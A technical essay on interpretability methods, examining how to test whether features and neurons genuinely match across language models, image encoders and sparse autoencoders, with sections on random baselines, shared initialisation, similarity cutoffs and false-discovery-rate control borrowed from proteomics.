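Lan and colleagues use these filters because they don't expect every feature to have a counterpart, and forcing matches on those without one would lower the score. They filter punctuation because a model can gather information about a sentence at its last token. In their example, two features fire on exclamation marks, one after a person's name and the other after a verb for eating. Matching them by their most active tokens would pair a feature for names with a feature for food. They also suspect that many-to-one pairs add noise, since such pairs collapse a region of one space into a single point of the other.

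These are sensible reasons, but the researchers also saw that the filters raised the scores. In a comparison of two SAEs trained on the same small model of children's stories, removing features that respond to full stops and padding raised the similarity score from 0.73 to 0.94. Removing features for seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73, so the gain comes from removing those particular features, not from having fewer pairs. Still, if researchers keep a filter partly because it improves the result, they are selecting the score, and readers need the unfiltered score too.

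To compute the score, the researchers used only the decoder directions of the surviving features. They arranged these as the rows of two tables, one per model, with matched features in corresponding rows. Their main measure, singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), first reduces each table to its main directions of variation. It then finds weighted sums of the columns in one table that correlate as strongly as possible, across rows, with weighted sums of the columns in the other. The score is the average of the highest correlations, and rotating either model's space does not change it.

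Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the score was 0.70, while random pairings of the same features averaged 0.009. A second measure, which compares the distances between features within each model, gave 0.195, against 0.0004 for random pairings. The comparison used only ten random pairings, so a permutation test could not give a p-value below 1/11, but the gap is so wide that a p-value is hardly necessary.

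#### How independent are the weights?

Decoder directions don't depend on which 22,500 tokens the researchers used, so noise in the activations can't inflate the score directly, as it does in the fMRI studies. The two measurements can also differ. In some comparisons, pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 had an SVCCA score of only 0.03.

Selection and scoring may also depend on each other in less obvious ways. Kriegeskorte and colleagues give the example of selecting voxels by the sum of their responses to two stimuli and then testing the difference. The test is biased if one stimulus has more data than the other, even though the sum and the difference look unrelated. They advise researchers to ask how they can be sure that selection cannot bias the result, rather than how it could.

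The likely link for SAE features is that those with related meanings often fire in the same passages and may also have similar decoder directions. Suppose the features of both models fall into topics, such as medicine and sports, and are paired across models at random within each topic. If topic accounts for half the variance along some direction in each space, SVCCA can find a correlation of 0.5 there, even though no feature has its own counterpart.

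The random-pairing null does not rule this out, because it tests only whether the pairing carries any information about the decoder geometry. A pairing that only gets the topics right would pass easily. The paper's experiments on groups of related features come closer to testing for individual counterparts, because the researchers shuffled partners within one group of concepts. Between layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, 24 pairs of emotion features scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling, and 228 pairs of time features scored 0.59, compared with 0.05. Not every group passed, since 21 pairs of country features in two Gemma models scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 after shuffling, with a p-value of 0.07.

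So the pairing seems to capture more than broad topics. It may not capture more than individual words, though, since the filter already guarantees that partners share a top token. If "love" lies near "hate" in both models, matching features by shared words alone would produce a high score. That would be a real similarity between the models, but it wouldn't depend on choosing the best match by correlation. Pairing each feature with a random one that shares a top token would show how much the correlations add.

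#### Repeating the whole procedure

A stricter null would permute whole passages in one model, search again for the best partners and reapply all the filters before computing SVCCA. The score under this null could be well above 0.009. After the shuffle, a passage about cardiology in one model might line up with a passage about football in the other. Several cardiology features would then match football features, and each group might be clustered in its own model's space. SVCCA allows any linear map between the spaces, so these matches would raise the score.

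The shared-word filter would presumably remove most of these false pairs. The researcher should therefore compare how many pairs survive the filter with the real pairing and after shuffling, as well as comparing the scores. If 20% of pairs survive with the real pairing and almost none after shuffling, the filter protects well against coincidence. The correlation floor of 0.1 protects much less, since unrelated features that fire only ten times in 22,500 tokens typically have a best match at about that level. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also recommend running the complete analysis on null data, including every selection step, but they warn that a clean result doesn't prove the analysis is sound.

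In the paper's additional experiments, using 90,000 tokens instead of 30,000 gave similar scores for the Pythia models, apart from one layer, and so did changing the source of the text. Sampling noise in the pairing therefore probably doesn't explain the overall pattern, but these checks don't address structural overlap.

Lan and colleagues also compared SAEs from Pythia-70m with SAEs from a copy in which they had replaced all weights outside the embedding layer with random numbers. The scores were very low, which they take as evidence that the method detects structure the model has learned and not just the sparsity of text. Only about 1% of pairs survived the filters. The natural comparison is with the 2 to 4% that survived in other experiments whose SAEs were also trained on only 100 million tokens, not with the usual 20 to 30%. Comparing two randomised models would be even more informative,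 because it could show how much similarity text alone produces when neither model has learned anything.

The training budget also affects how high the scores are. Two SAEs that differed only in their seed, both trained on 100 million tokens from Pythia-70m, had an average SVCCA score of 0.376 when compared at the same layer, far below the 0.70 between two different Gemma models. An SVCCA score therefore depends on both the quality of the dictionaries and the similarity of the networks. We can't read 0.70 as the share of features that two models have in common.

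The paper computes its activation correlations on the same data it uses to choose the pairs. In the Llama comparison, that data was 10,000 tokens, and the surviving pairs had an average correlation of 0.66. Measuring those pairs again on new documents would require no search and very little computation.

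## Do trained dictionaries match better than partly random ones?

The nulls so far shuffle, rotate or re-pair the units of trained networks or dictionaries, so they don't measure how much similarity the training procedure produces on its own. Two SAEs trained on the same layer receive activations with the same mean and covariance, share an architecture and sometimes start from the same weights. Any of these can make their features alike, even if neither SAE has found anything the network uses.

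Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, measured one such effect. They grouped activations from Pythia-160M into 4,096 clusters and treated the centre of each cluster as a direction. Pairs of these directions had an average cosine of 0.36, because the activations share a large mean. Subtracting the mean first brought the average cosine close to zero. If the directions in two dictionaries shared this mean but were otherwise random, the chance level for a best match would be about 0.44 instead of 0.125. A rotation baseline would not account for this shared mean, or for any other region that two dictionaries share.

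### Controls that remove one ingredient

A researcher can measure such effects by training a second dictionary with one ingredient missing and matching the first dictionary to it. Only the comparison in the last row of the table needs no extra training.

| Control | What is random or missing | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen-decoder SAE | Decoder directions stay at their random starting values | Real activations and a trained encoder |
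| Soft-frozen-decoder SAE | Each decoder direction keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start | Real activations, a trained encoder and some decoder movement |
| Frozen-encoder SAE | Encoder directions stay at their random starting values | Real activations, a trained decoder and trained activation thresholds |
| SAE on Gaussian data | All structure in the activations beyond their mean and covariance | The full training procedure |
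| SAE on an untrained network | Everything the network learned | The text, the network's architecture and SAE training |
| Permuted matches | Which feature gets which partner | Both trained dictionaries |

A Gaussian distribution is fully determined by its mean and covariance. If a trained dictionary matches one trained on Gaussian data, the similarity must come from the mean, the covariance, the training procedure or chance.

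Untrained networks can preserve the sparse structure of their inputs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) give a linear argument for this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Suppose an input is a sparse combination of features, x = Dz, where D holds the feature directions and z is mostly zeros. A random weight matrix W maps x to Wx = (WD)z, which has new directions but the same sparse activations z. Dictionaries trained on two random networks given the same text could therefore contain features with perfectly correlated activations.

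Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. One version was the model before any training. In another, they redrew every weight matrix from a Gaussian with the mean and variance of the trained matrix, and in a third they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings. Automatic interpretability scores were similar for trained and randomised networks, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to about chance only when the researchers gave each occurrence of a token a fresh random embedding, so that the same token no longer produced the same input.

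Features from the randomised networks tended to fire on one token or a few, while features from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Single-token features should be easy to match by their activations across any two networks, trained or not. A match rate between two untrained networks would measure how much of the similarity comes from the text alone, but Heap and colleagues scored each dictionary separately, so they did not calculate one.

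### A test with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features were known. They drew 3,200 true features as random directions in 100 dimensions and made each input a sum of about 20 of them. They trained four SAE architectures with 3,200 features each and scored every true feature by its highest cosine similarity with any learned decoder direction.

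An SAE that had learned nothing would average about 0.34 on this score, which is the chance level for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions (0.335 by the definition in the earlier table, with a median of 0.344). But random directions would almost never reach the 0.8 cutoff, so chance can't explain a feature that passes it.

When all true features were equally frequent, three architectures (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none of them. For BatchTopK, 3 of the 3,200 features scored above 0.8. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, recovered 99.9%. The researchers attribute the difference to the softer sparsity limits of the other three.

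In a more realistic version, the true features' frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million inputs to 6 in a hundred. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Yet all four explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. The others could explain this much with so few features because the most frequent 8% of the features account for about 55% of all firings.

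### How well random directions reconstruct

The three architectures that failed the equal-frequency test still explained about 67% of the variance. A dictionary of random directions could explain almost as much, for the same reason that best matches look good by chance.

Suppose x is an input of length one with no relation to the dictionary. An encoder selects the k directions that have the highest cosines with x, out of m random ones, and reconstructs x as a multiple of Σ cᵢdᵢ, where cᵢ is the cosine of direction dᵢ with x. Let S be the sum of the squared cosines. Each dᵢ is cᵢx plus a random part roughly perpendicular to x and to the other random parts. The sum is therefore Sx plus noise with a squared length of about S, and the best multiple of it explains a share of the variance equal to

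S² / (S² + S) = S / (1 + S)

With 20 of 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, S is about 1.6, and the random dictionary explains about 62%. The failing SAEs explained only slightly more, 67%.

The formula also comes close on real language models. Korznikov and colleagues trained frozen-decoder SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, whose layers have 2,304 dimensions, and with 131,072 features on Llama-3-8B, whose layers have 4,096. With about 160 features active per token, the formula predicts 41% for Gemma and 30% for Llama. The frozen decoders with evenly spread directions explained 40 to 46% for Gemma and 27 to 29% for Llama. Real activations are not evenly spread, so the agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that most of what these SAEs achieve comes from selecting the best of many random directions.

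### Frozen baselines on language models

Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary SAEs with all three frozen baselines on tasks commonly used to judge dictionaries. For interpretability, one language model describes a feature, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate it. For sparse probing, the researchers choose the feature whose average activation best separates texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and train a classifier on that feature. For causal editing, they replace feature values to change one fact, such as the country a city is in, and check that other facts about the city stay the same.

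The best baseline scored close to the trained SAE on each task, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability (the paper also gives 0.88), 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The table below gives the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
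| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline performs about as well as the trained SAEs on every task. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing and the soft-frozen decoder on editing, so quoting the best baseline for each task makes the baselines look slightly better than they are. The frozen decoder in this table also uses directions drawn from the covariance of real activations, which raised its explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-feature probing and in 20 of 30 on editing, with three seeds each.

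The editing scores are hard to interpret outside this layer. The score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52. Because the trained SAEs scored so close to 0.5, even a baseline that had no effect would score about as well.

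Each baseline also trains at least one of the encoder and decoder. A feature's activations come from the encoder, so a dictionary with a frozen decoder can still have features that respond to meaningful text. Freezing the encoder is a stricter test of interpretability and probing, and that baseline did worse. In its BatchTopK version, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

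The soft-frozen decoder is much less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of any starting direction having a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, so the decoder almost certainly can't align with that feature exactly. But it can easily align partially. In 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random starts has a cosine of about 0.09 with the feature. The 0.8 limit lets that direction turn by up to 37° from its start, which can raise the cosine to about 0.67, far higher than random directions would reach. Even with the limit tightened to 0.95, a cosine of about 0.39 is possible.

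These results show that a good score on such tasks is weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features. They don't show that partly random dictionaries would match each other, because Korznikov and colleagues scored each dictionary separately, and two dictionaries with quite different features could score equally well.

### Removing a feature and its match

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether matched features have the same function. Li used two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into a set of vectors, called tokens, much as a language model represents text. Each of the three settings had five SAEs that differed only in their seed. Li sampled 128 features from each SAE and used decoder cosine to match them one to one with features in each of the other four, giving 2,560 pairs per setting.

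For each pair, Li removed the first feature's contribution from every token at one layer, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in the encoder's output, δ₁. Removing the partner instead gave a second change, δ₂. The pair passed if

Σ‖δ₂ − δ₁‖² / Σ‖δ₁‖² ≤ 0.25

where the sums run over 500 images that had played no part in training the SAEs. A partner that had no effect would score 1, and one with an unrelated effect of the same size would score about 2.

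| Setting | Matched pairs that pass | Random decoder | Gaussian data | Permuted matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 0 of 3,200 | not trained | 0 of 1,536 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 0 of 3,200 | 0 of 2,560 | 0 of 1,536 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 0 of 3,200 | 1 of 2,560 | 0 of 1,536 |

Li chose the bound of 0.25, the random-decoder control and the Gaussian control before measuring these three settings. Li added the permuted control afterwards, giving each feature the partner of another sampled feature from the same SAE. None of the 4,608 permuted pairs passed, compared with 640 of the 1,536 correctly matched pairs for the same features.

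The zeros are less impressive than they look, because two of the controls had almost no chance of passing. At the layer where the removal takes place, the error can be written as

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the features' activations over the image tokens, and r is the size of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. Whatever r is, this error is at least 1 − (cρ)², so it can't be 0.25 or less unless cρ is at least 0.87. Both encoders have 768 dimensions, in which the best of 6,144 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.13 with a target. Even with perfectly matched activations, the error would be at least 0.98. The later layers would have to remove most of the difference for such a pair to pass.

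Permuting the matches has a similar weakness. It doesn't repeat the search for the best partner, and two arbitrary features seldom have a cosine near 0.87. The permutation does rule out the possibility that removing almost any trained feature has about the same effect.

The Gaussian control is more informative because its decoder learns freely and Li repeated the matching for it, so its pairs could have had high cosines. Only one of 5,120 pairs passed. Therefore, in the two settings where this control exists, the training procedure and the covariance of the activations can't explain the pairs that pass.

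A high cosine did not guarantee that a pair would pass. At DINOv2's layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs with both encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 failed. Li also copied each SAE, keeping the decoder directions but reassigning them to different encoder directions. Every feature then had a partner with a decoder cosine of 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed in any setting because the partners fired on the wrong tokens.

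Feature splitting seems to explain few of the failures. Li counted a match as weak if either cosine was at or below 0.7, and replaced each weak match with a fitted combination of all the features in the second SAE. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 cases, and the combination reproduced the original effect in at most 11 of them.

Korznikov and colleagues' findings are compatible with Li's. An encoder can learn to use whichever random directions it is given well, so an SAE with a frozen decoder can reconstruct activations and separate concepts reasonably well. A second SAE with different random directions can do the same, but its features will add different vectors to the layer, so removing one of them will not have the same effect as removing a feature from the first SAE.

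The same reasoning limits the use of a partly random dictionary as a matching null. A soft-frozen feature in Gemma could respond to exactly the same text as a trained feature, yet their decoder cosine could be at most about 0.67. That is below both the common cutoff of 0.7 and the 0.87 that Li's bound requires at the edited layer. A match rate of zero with such a dictionary therefore follows mostly from the constraint and isn't evidence that its features are meaningless.

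### Shared starting weights

The comparison changes if the two dictionaries start from the same weights. Two frozen-decoder SAEs with the same seed have identical decoder directions, so each direction has a cosine of 1 with its match even though neither decoder has learned anything.

Ordinary SAEs can show a weaker version of the same effect. If two features start from the same direction, drift in unrelated ways, and each end with a cosine of c with that start, their cosine with each other is about c². They therefore pass a cutoff of 0.7 whenever c is above 0.84, even though training has not made them converge. The size of this effect depends on how far features move during training. Korznikov and colleagues found that one JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, against a final value of 0.86, while most of its decoder directions were still close to their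 random starts.

Balagansky and colleagues (2024) matched features between SAEs on neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using the public Gemma Scope collection. The DeepMind interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection began from the same random seed, and Paulo and Belrose concluded that the successful matches likely depend on this. Neighbouring layers carry similar information, so some of the matches may be real, but the shared seed makes it hard to say how many.

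If two SAEs are initialized separately, a one-to-one assignment should pair only about one feature with the feature at the same index in the other dictionary. If it pairs thousands this way, a shared initialization has probably guided the matching. Retraining one of the SAEs from a new seed would then show how many matches remain.

Brzozowski and Chung directly tested the effect of initialization in archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 to make dictionaries more stable. These SAEs restrict each decoder direction to a weighted average of cluster centres, though the version researchers use in practice allows small deviations. Every run starts with the same cluster centres as its directions, so the dictionaries are identical before training begins.

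When Brzozowski and Chung gave ordinary TopK SAEs the same shared start, the average cosine between matched features rose from 0.57 to 0.93 on DINOv2 and from 0.80 to 0.89 on Pythia-160M. Archetypal SAEs reached only 0.76 and 0.83, so their apparent stability didn't require the restriction. Brzozowski and Chung used one set of training settings, and their DINOv2 data came only from images of rabbits.

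They also trained archetypal SAEs on Pythia, starting from different random weights. The average best-match cosine began at about 0.12, close to the chance level for 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, and rose to about 0.65 after 50 million tokens. For ordinary SAEs with different starting weights, it reached about 0.83. Brzozowski and Chung call this convergence stabilisation, to distinguish it from agreement between two finished dictionaries. Measuring the best match both before and after training is an easy way to tell the two apart.

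## Where should the threshold lie when thousands of units are tested?

Researchers often use a single cutoff to decide both whether a match beats chance and whether the two units are similar enough to count as the same. With enough text, they can usually tell whether a match beats chance. But however much text they have, how similar the units must be depends on what they want to conclude from the match.

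### Significance and strength

In the earlier GPT-2 medium example, with an effective sample of one million tokens, an unrelated neuron's best match had a correlation of about 0.004. A best-match correlation of 0.01 would be ten standard errors from zero, which is still significant after correcting for all 9.7 billion pairs. But the partner would explain only 0.01% of the neuron's variance.

Because both networks process the same text, nearly every unit passes the test given enough text. A procedure that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of declared matches that are false, would then correctly declare nearly every unit matched, but it doesn't identify which matches are close.

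A researcher can combine the two requirements by choosing a minimum correlation, such as 0.5, and testing whether the true correlation exceeds it, instead of testing against zero. With an effective sample of 10,000 and roughly normal activations, a correlation near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.0075. A pair chosen on other documents would need a measured correlation of about 0.512 to pass at the 5% level.

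A high percentile under a null distribution is no substitute for that choice. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines a study that treated a cosine of 0.8 between two language-model responses as convergence. That cutoff was at the 99.95th percentile of the study's null distribution, but responses to the same prompt share a language, a topic and a style even when their ideas differ. Among pairs of responses that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the median cosine was already 0.70 to 0.72. Passing 0.8 only modestly predicted whether two responses expressed the same idea. A permutation null for units has the same weakness if the networks have a lot of structure in common.

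### How far the cutoff moves the count

Nandan and colleagues show how much a match rate can depend on the cutoff. They compared five GPT-2 small models at 25%, 50% and 75% of their training, using 5 million tokens. They took model a as the reference, computed each neuron's excess correlation with each of the other four models separately, and called the neuron universal for a pair of models if its excess was above 0.5. They repeated the count with cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.6. The table gives the share of universal neurons, averaged over the comparisons.

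| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, so the counts of universal neurons at 300,000 steps are about 4,180, 2,100 and 890. Raising the cutoff by 0.1 removes half or more of them. Tripling the training from 100,000 to 300,000 steps adds only about a fifth more at every cutoff, so the increase with training is much more reliable than any single percentage.

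The 5.71% isn't directly comparable with the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 small with the same cutoff, because they averaged each neuron's excess over four models before applying the cutoff and used 100 million tokens. Sampling noise probably isn't the main reason for the difference. Even if dependence between tokens reduced the effective sample from 5 million tokens to 50,000, the best match among 36,864 unrelated candidates would have a correlation of only about 0.02, except for neurons that rarely fire.

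Nandan and colleagues also report that over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints. Some of the others may have had an excess just above 0.5 that then fell slightly below it. To test whether universal neurons matter, the researchers set the outputs of all neurons above a cutoff to zero. This changed the model's predictions much more than zeroing the other neurons did, and the pattern was similar at all three cutoffs. This result doesn't support any particular cutoff, because the neurons above 0.4 include those above 0.6, and those alone could cause the whole effect. Removing only the neurons between 0.4 and 0.5 would test whether the weaker matches matter too.

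### The conventional cutoffs

For neurons, the threshold of 0.5 is only a convention, which Nandan and colleagues adopted from Gurnee and colleagues. The same excess can also describe very different matches. A best match of 0.55 with a baseline of 0.05 and a best match of 0.95 with a baseline of 0.45 both have an excess of 0.5. The partner explains 30% of the neuron's variance in the first case and 90% in the second.

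For dictionary features, the usual cutoff is a cosine of 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46°. Paulo and Belrose had some reason to use this cutoff, since their scores formed two clusters. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adopts their cutoff, and Gerasimov and colleagues cite another earlier paper for the same value. Scores from a different comparison may not form two clusters, so a researcher who borrows the cutoff should plot the scores first.

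Gerasimov and colleagues varied the cutoff for several types of SAE. As the cutoff rose, the share of features that nearly always reappeared fell for every type, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. Nandan and colleagues' training trend likewise held across cutoffs, although the percentages changed. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks trained to solve differential equations, reports the shares above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 together with the mean and median cosine. Reporting these takes almost no extra work and lets readers see how sensitive the result is to the cutoff.

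A better way to justify a cutoff is to show that it predicts something the researcher cares about. Li did this for the test described earlier, in which a pair passes if removing either feature has nearly the same effect on an image encoder's output. Using 2,560 pairs from a separate setting, Li fitted the cutoffs that best predicted the result. They were 0.71 for the encoder cosine and 0.96 for the decoder cosine, so a decoder cosine of 0.7 is far too lenient for this purpose. These cutoffs predicted the result correctly for 2,505 of the pairs, and in the three main settings they were wrong for only 57 to 86 of 2,560 pairs.

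Li still had to make a decision about strength by choosing how large a difference in effect to allow. With the chosen bound of 0.25, 12% of pairs passed at DINOv2's layer 6. A bound of 0.1 would have passed 7.5%, and a bound of 0.5 would have passed 16.3%. But an error in the output is easier to interpret than an angle between two directions, so readers can judge whether the bound suits their purpose.

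### A cutoff from the permutation maximum

The strictest common standard limits the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of declaring even one false match. With a permutation null, a researcher would:

1. Shuffle the second network's documents and find every unit's best match again.
2. Record the highest of these scores over all units.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until there are K such maxima, then add the highest real score to the list.
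4. Sort the list from lowest to highest, and take the value in position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff.
5. Declare a match for every unit whose real score is above the cutoff.

Gröger and colleagues apply this procedure, called maxT, to layers rather than units. At the 5% level it needs only 19 shuffles, though the cutoff is more stable with a few hundred. For two copies of GPT-2 medium with an effective sample of one million, the cutoff would be about 0.007 if activations are well behaved. Even a cutoff that limits the chance of any false match among 98,304 neurons to 5% is therefore a very weak correlation.

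The weakness of this procedure is that the noisiest units set the cutoff for all the others. If 300 features in each of two dictionaries each fire on just one of 22,500 tokens, about four pairs will fire on the same token by chance. In about 98% of shuffles, the highest null score will be 1, so no unit can pass, however good its match. Dropping rare features first solves this particular problem.

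Dividing each score by an estimate of its noise can also help, but it can make things worse if that estimate is noisy. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) searched for the SAE feature whose average activation differed most between two groups of prompts. It used raw differences because standardised ones looked larger under random group labels than under the real ones. The largest raw difference was 31.55, whereas the largest under random labels averaged 1.43 over 200 shuffles. No shuffle reached the observed value, so the p-value is 1/201, or just under 0.005. More shuffles might have made it much smaller.

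### Controlling the false discovery rate

Avoiding even one error is stricter than most studies of matching need. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the false discovery rate*, proposed limiting the expected share of false discoveries instead. For m units and a target rate q, their procedure works as follows:

1. Compute a p-value for each unit's best match.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ to p₍ₘ₎.
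3. Find the largest i for which p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i/m) × q.
4. Declare a match for the i units with the smallest p-values.

The limit becomes more lenient as the list of matches grows, because a longer list can contain more false matches while the proportion of false matches stays the same. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) describes a cancer drug trial that measured 18 outcomes. At the 5% level, a procedure that controls the family-wise error rate accepts two effects, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate, accepts four. If no unit has a true match, every declared match is false, and the two error rates are equal.

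Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests, but units in one network are often compared with the same candidates on the same text, so their tests may not be independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli showed that the procedure still works under a form of positive dependence, in which a higher score for one unmatched unit never makes high scores for the others less likely. One-sided tests on normally distributed scores meet this condition if no unmatched unit's score correlates negatively with any other score.

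Best-match scores may well come close to this condition, but nobody seems to have proved that they meet it. For any other kind of dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli replace q with

q / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m)

For 98,304 units, the sum is about 12.1, so a target of 5% becomes 0.41%. That is a large reduction just to protect against unusual kinds of dependence. A researcher could report both versions, and if they give nearly the same list, the choice between them doesn't matter.

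### Counting matches to decoys

Another approach comes from proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. A mass spectrometer measures fragments of peptides, which are short pieces of protein. Software then compares each spectrum with many peptides in a database and keeps the highest-scoring one. Spectra whose correct peptide is missing from the database still get a best match. The method in *Target-decoy search strategy for increased confidence in large-scale protein identifications* (2007) adds reversed or shuffled sequences, called decoys, that should not exist in the sample. Any match to a decoy must be wrong, so decoy matches show how often wrong matches reach a given score.

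For units, the shuffled second network can serve as the decoy. At a cutoff x, the researcher counts the units whose best match passes x in the real comparison, N_real(x), and in the shuffled one, N_null(x). The estimated false discovery rate is

π₀ × N_null(x) / N_real(x)

where π₀ is the share of units with no true match. Setting π₀ to 1 is the cautious choice. If 6,000 features pass a cutoff of 0.3 in the real comparison and 900 pass after shuffling, the estimate is 15%. If 4,500 and 90 pass a cutoff of 0.4, it is 2%. Averaging N_null over several shuffles makes the estimate more stable. *A cross-validation scheme for machine learning algorithms in shotgun proteomics* describes the same kind of calculation for separate searches of the real and decoy databases.

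More often, proteomics researchers search one database that combines real peptides and decoys, so each spectrum matches one or the other. If a wrong match is equally likely to be to a real peptide or a decoy, the number of decoy matches above a cutoff estimates the number of wrong matches to real peptides. *A theoretical foundation of the target-decoy search strategy* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2015) proves that the ratio of decoy matches to real-peptide matches does not, on average, understate the false discovery rate at a fixed cutoff.

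However, they also show that using this ratio to choose the cutoff can fail badly. Suppose every match is wrong and the target rate is 1%. Half the time, the highest-scoring match is to a real peptide rather than a decoy. The estimated rate at that score is then 0/1, so the procedure accepts a false match, and the actual false discovery rate is at least 50%. Adding one to the number of decoys fixes this if wrong matches are independent. At a target of 1%, the procedure then can't accept any list of fewer than 100 matches.

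Two of these assumptions are doubtful for units. If a researcher mixes real candidates with shuffled decoys, the best match for an unmatched unit will usually be a real candidate, because only the real ones respond to the same text. Counting decoy matches then underestimates how many high scores come from structural overlap. Random mixtures of the layer's neurons would be better decoys in this respect, though they are too dense to resemble rarely active neurons.

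Near-duplicate units also break the independence assumption. He et al. describe the same problem with repeated spectra of one peptide, which can all be wrong in the same way, and they get a guarantee only after counting each peptide once. The equivalent in GPT-2 medium would be to count the 105 start-of-sequence neurons as one group.

Another kind of decoy is the knockoff, an artificial variable that imitates the correlations among the real ones but has no relation of its own to the outcome. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses knockoffs to test which SAE features are associated with an outcome, which is a different problem from matching. It describes normally distributed knockoffs as a practical choice. These would have the same drawback as random mixtures if used as decoys in matching, because they can copy the features' correlations but not their sparsity.

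Decoys can fail in practice even when the theory is sound. In *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025) tested proteomics software by adding peptides to its search that should not be in the sample, without marking which ones they were. None of the three tools tested on one common type of data consistently kept the false discovery rate at the stated level.

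A researcher could test a matching procedure in the same way by planting unmatched units in the first network. Suppose there are as many planted units as real ones, and the procedure declares 1,000 matches at a stated false-match rate of 5%. If 80 of those matches involve planted units, we would expect about 80 false matches among the real units too, so the true rate is about 16%. Wen and colleagues found that many studies count only the planted errors. That would give 8% here, which is only a lower bound. The planted units should come from a different source than the decoys, because otherwise the two could share the same flaw.

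### How many shuffles does a p-value need?

With K shuffles, a p-value can't be lower than 1/(K + 1). This limit matters when thousands of units are tested but only a few match.

Suppose a researcher wants to declare 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium, the number that Gurnee and colleagues found above their cutoff, at a false discovery rate of 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure requires the largest of the 1,253 p-values to be at most

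(1,253 / 98,304) × 0.05 ≈ 0.00064

Reaching this threshold requires at least 1,569 shuffles, and with that minimum, each of the 1,253 neurons would have to score higher than all of its null scores. Each shuffle requires another 9.7 billion correlations per pair of models, so 1,569 shuffles require about 15 trillion per pair. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version needs about 19,000 shuffles. The same arithmetic applies to random rotations if the researcher wants a p-value for each neuron's excess.

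With too few shuffles, the procedure can declare either no matches or a very large number of them. With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002, and the procedure must declare at least 3,925 matches if it declares any. Circular shifts by whole passages can make this worse, because a corpus of 150 passages has only 149 shifts other than the original order. However many shifts the researcher draws, the smallest possible number of matches above zero is then at least 13,108. Permuting the passages avoids this limit because the number of possible orders is enormous.

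Leaving out the added one in the p-value formula makes the test invalid, even though it appears to solve the problem by allowing p-values of zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives an example with 30,000 genes and 1,000 permutations. Even if no gene has an effect, about 30 will exceed all their permuted values and get a p-value of zero. These false discoveries remain significant after any correction for multiple tests. With 98,304 unrelated neurons and 500 shuffles, there would be about 196 false discoveries of this kind.

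### When a pooled null misleads

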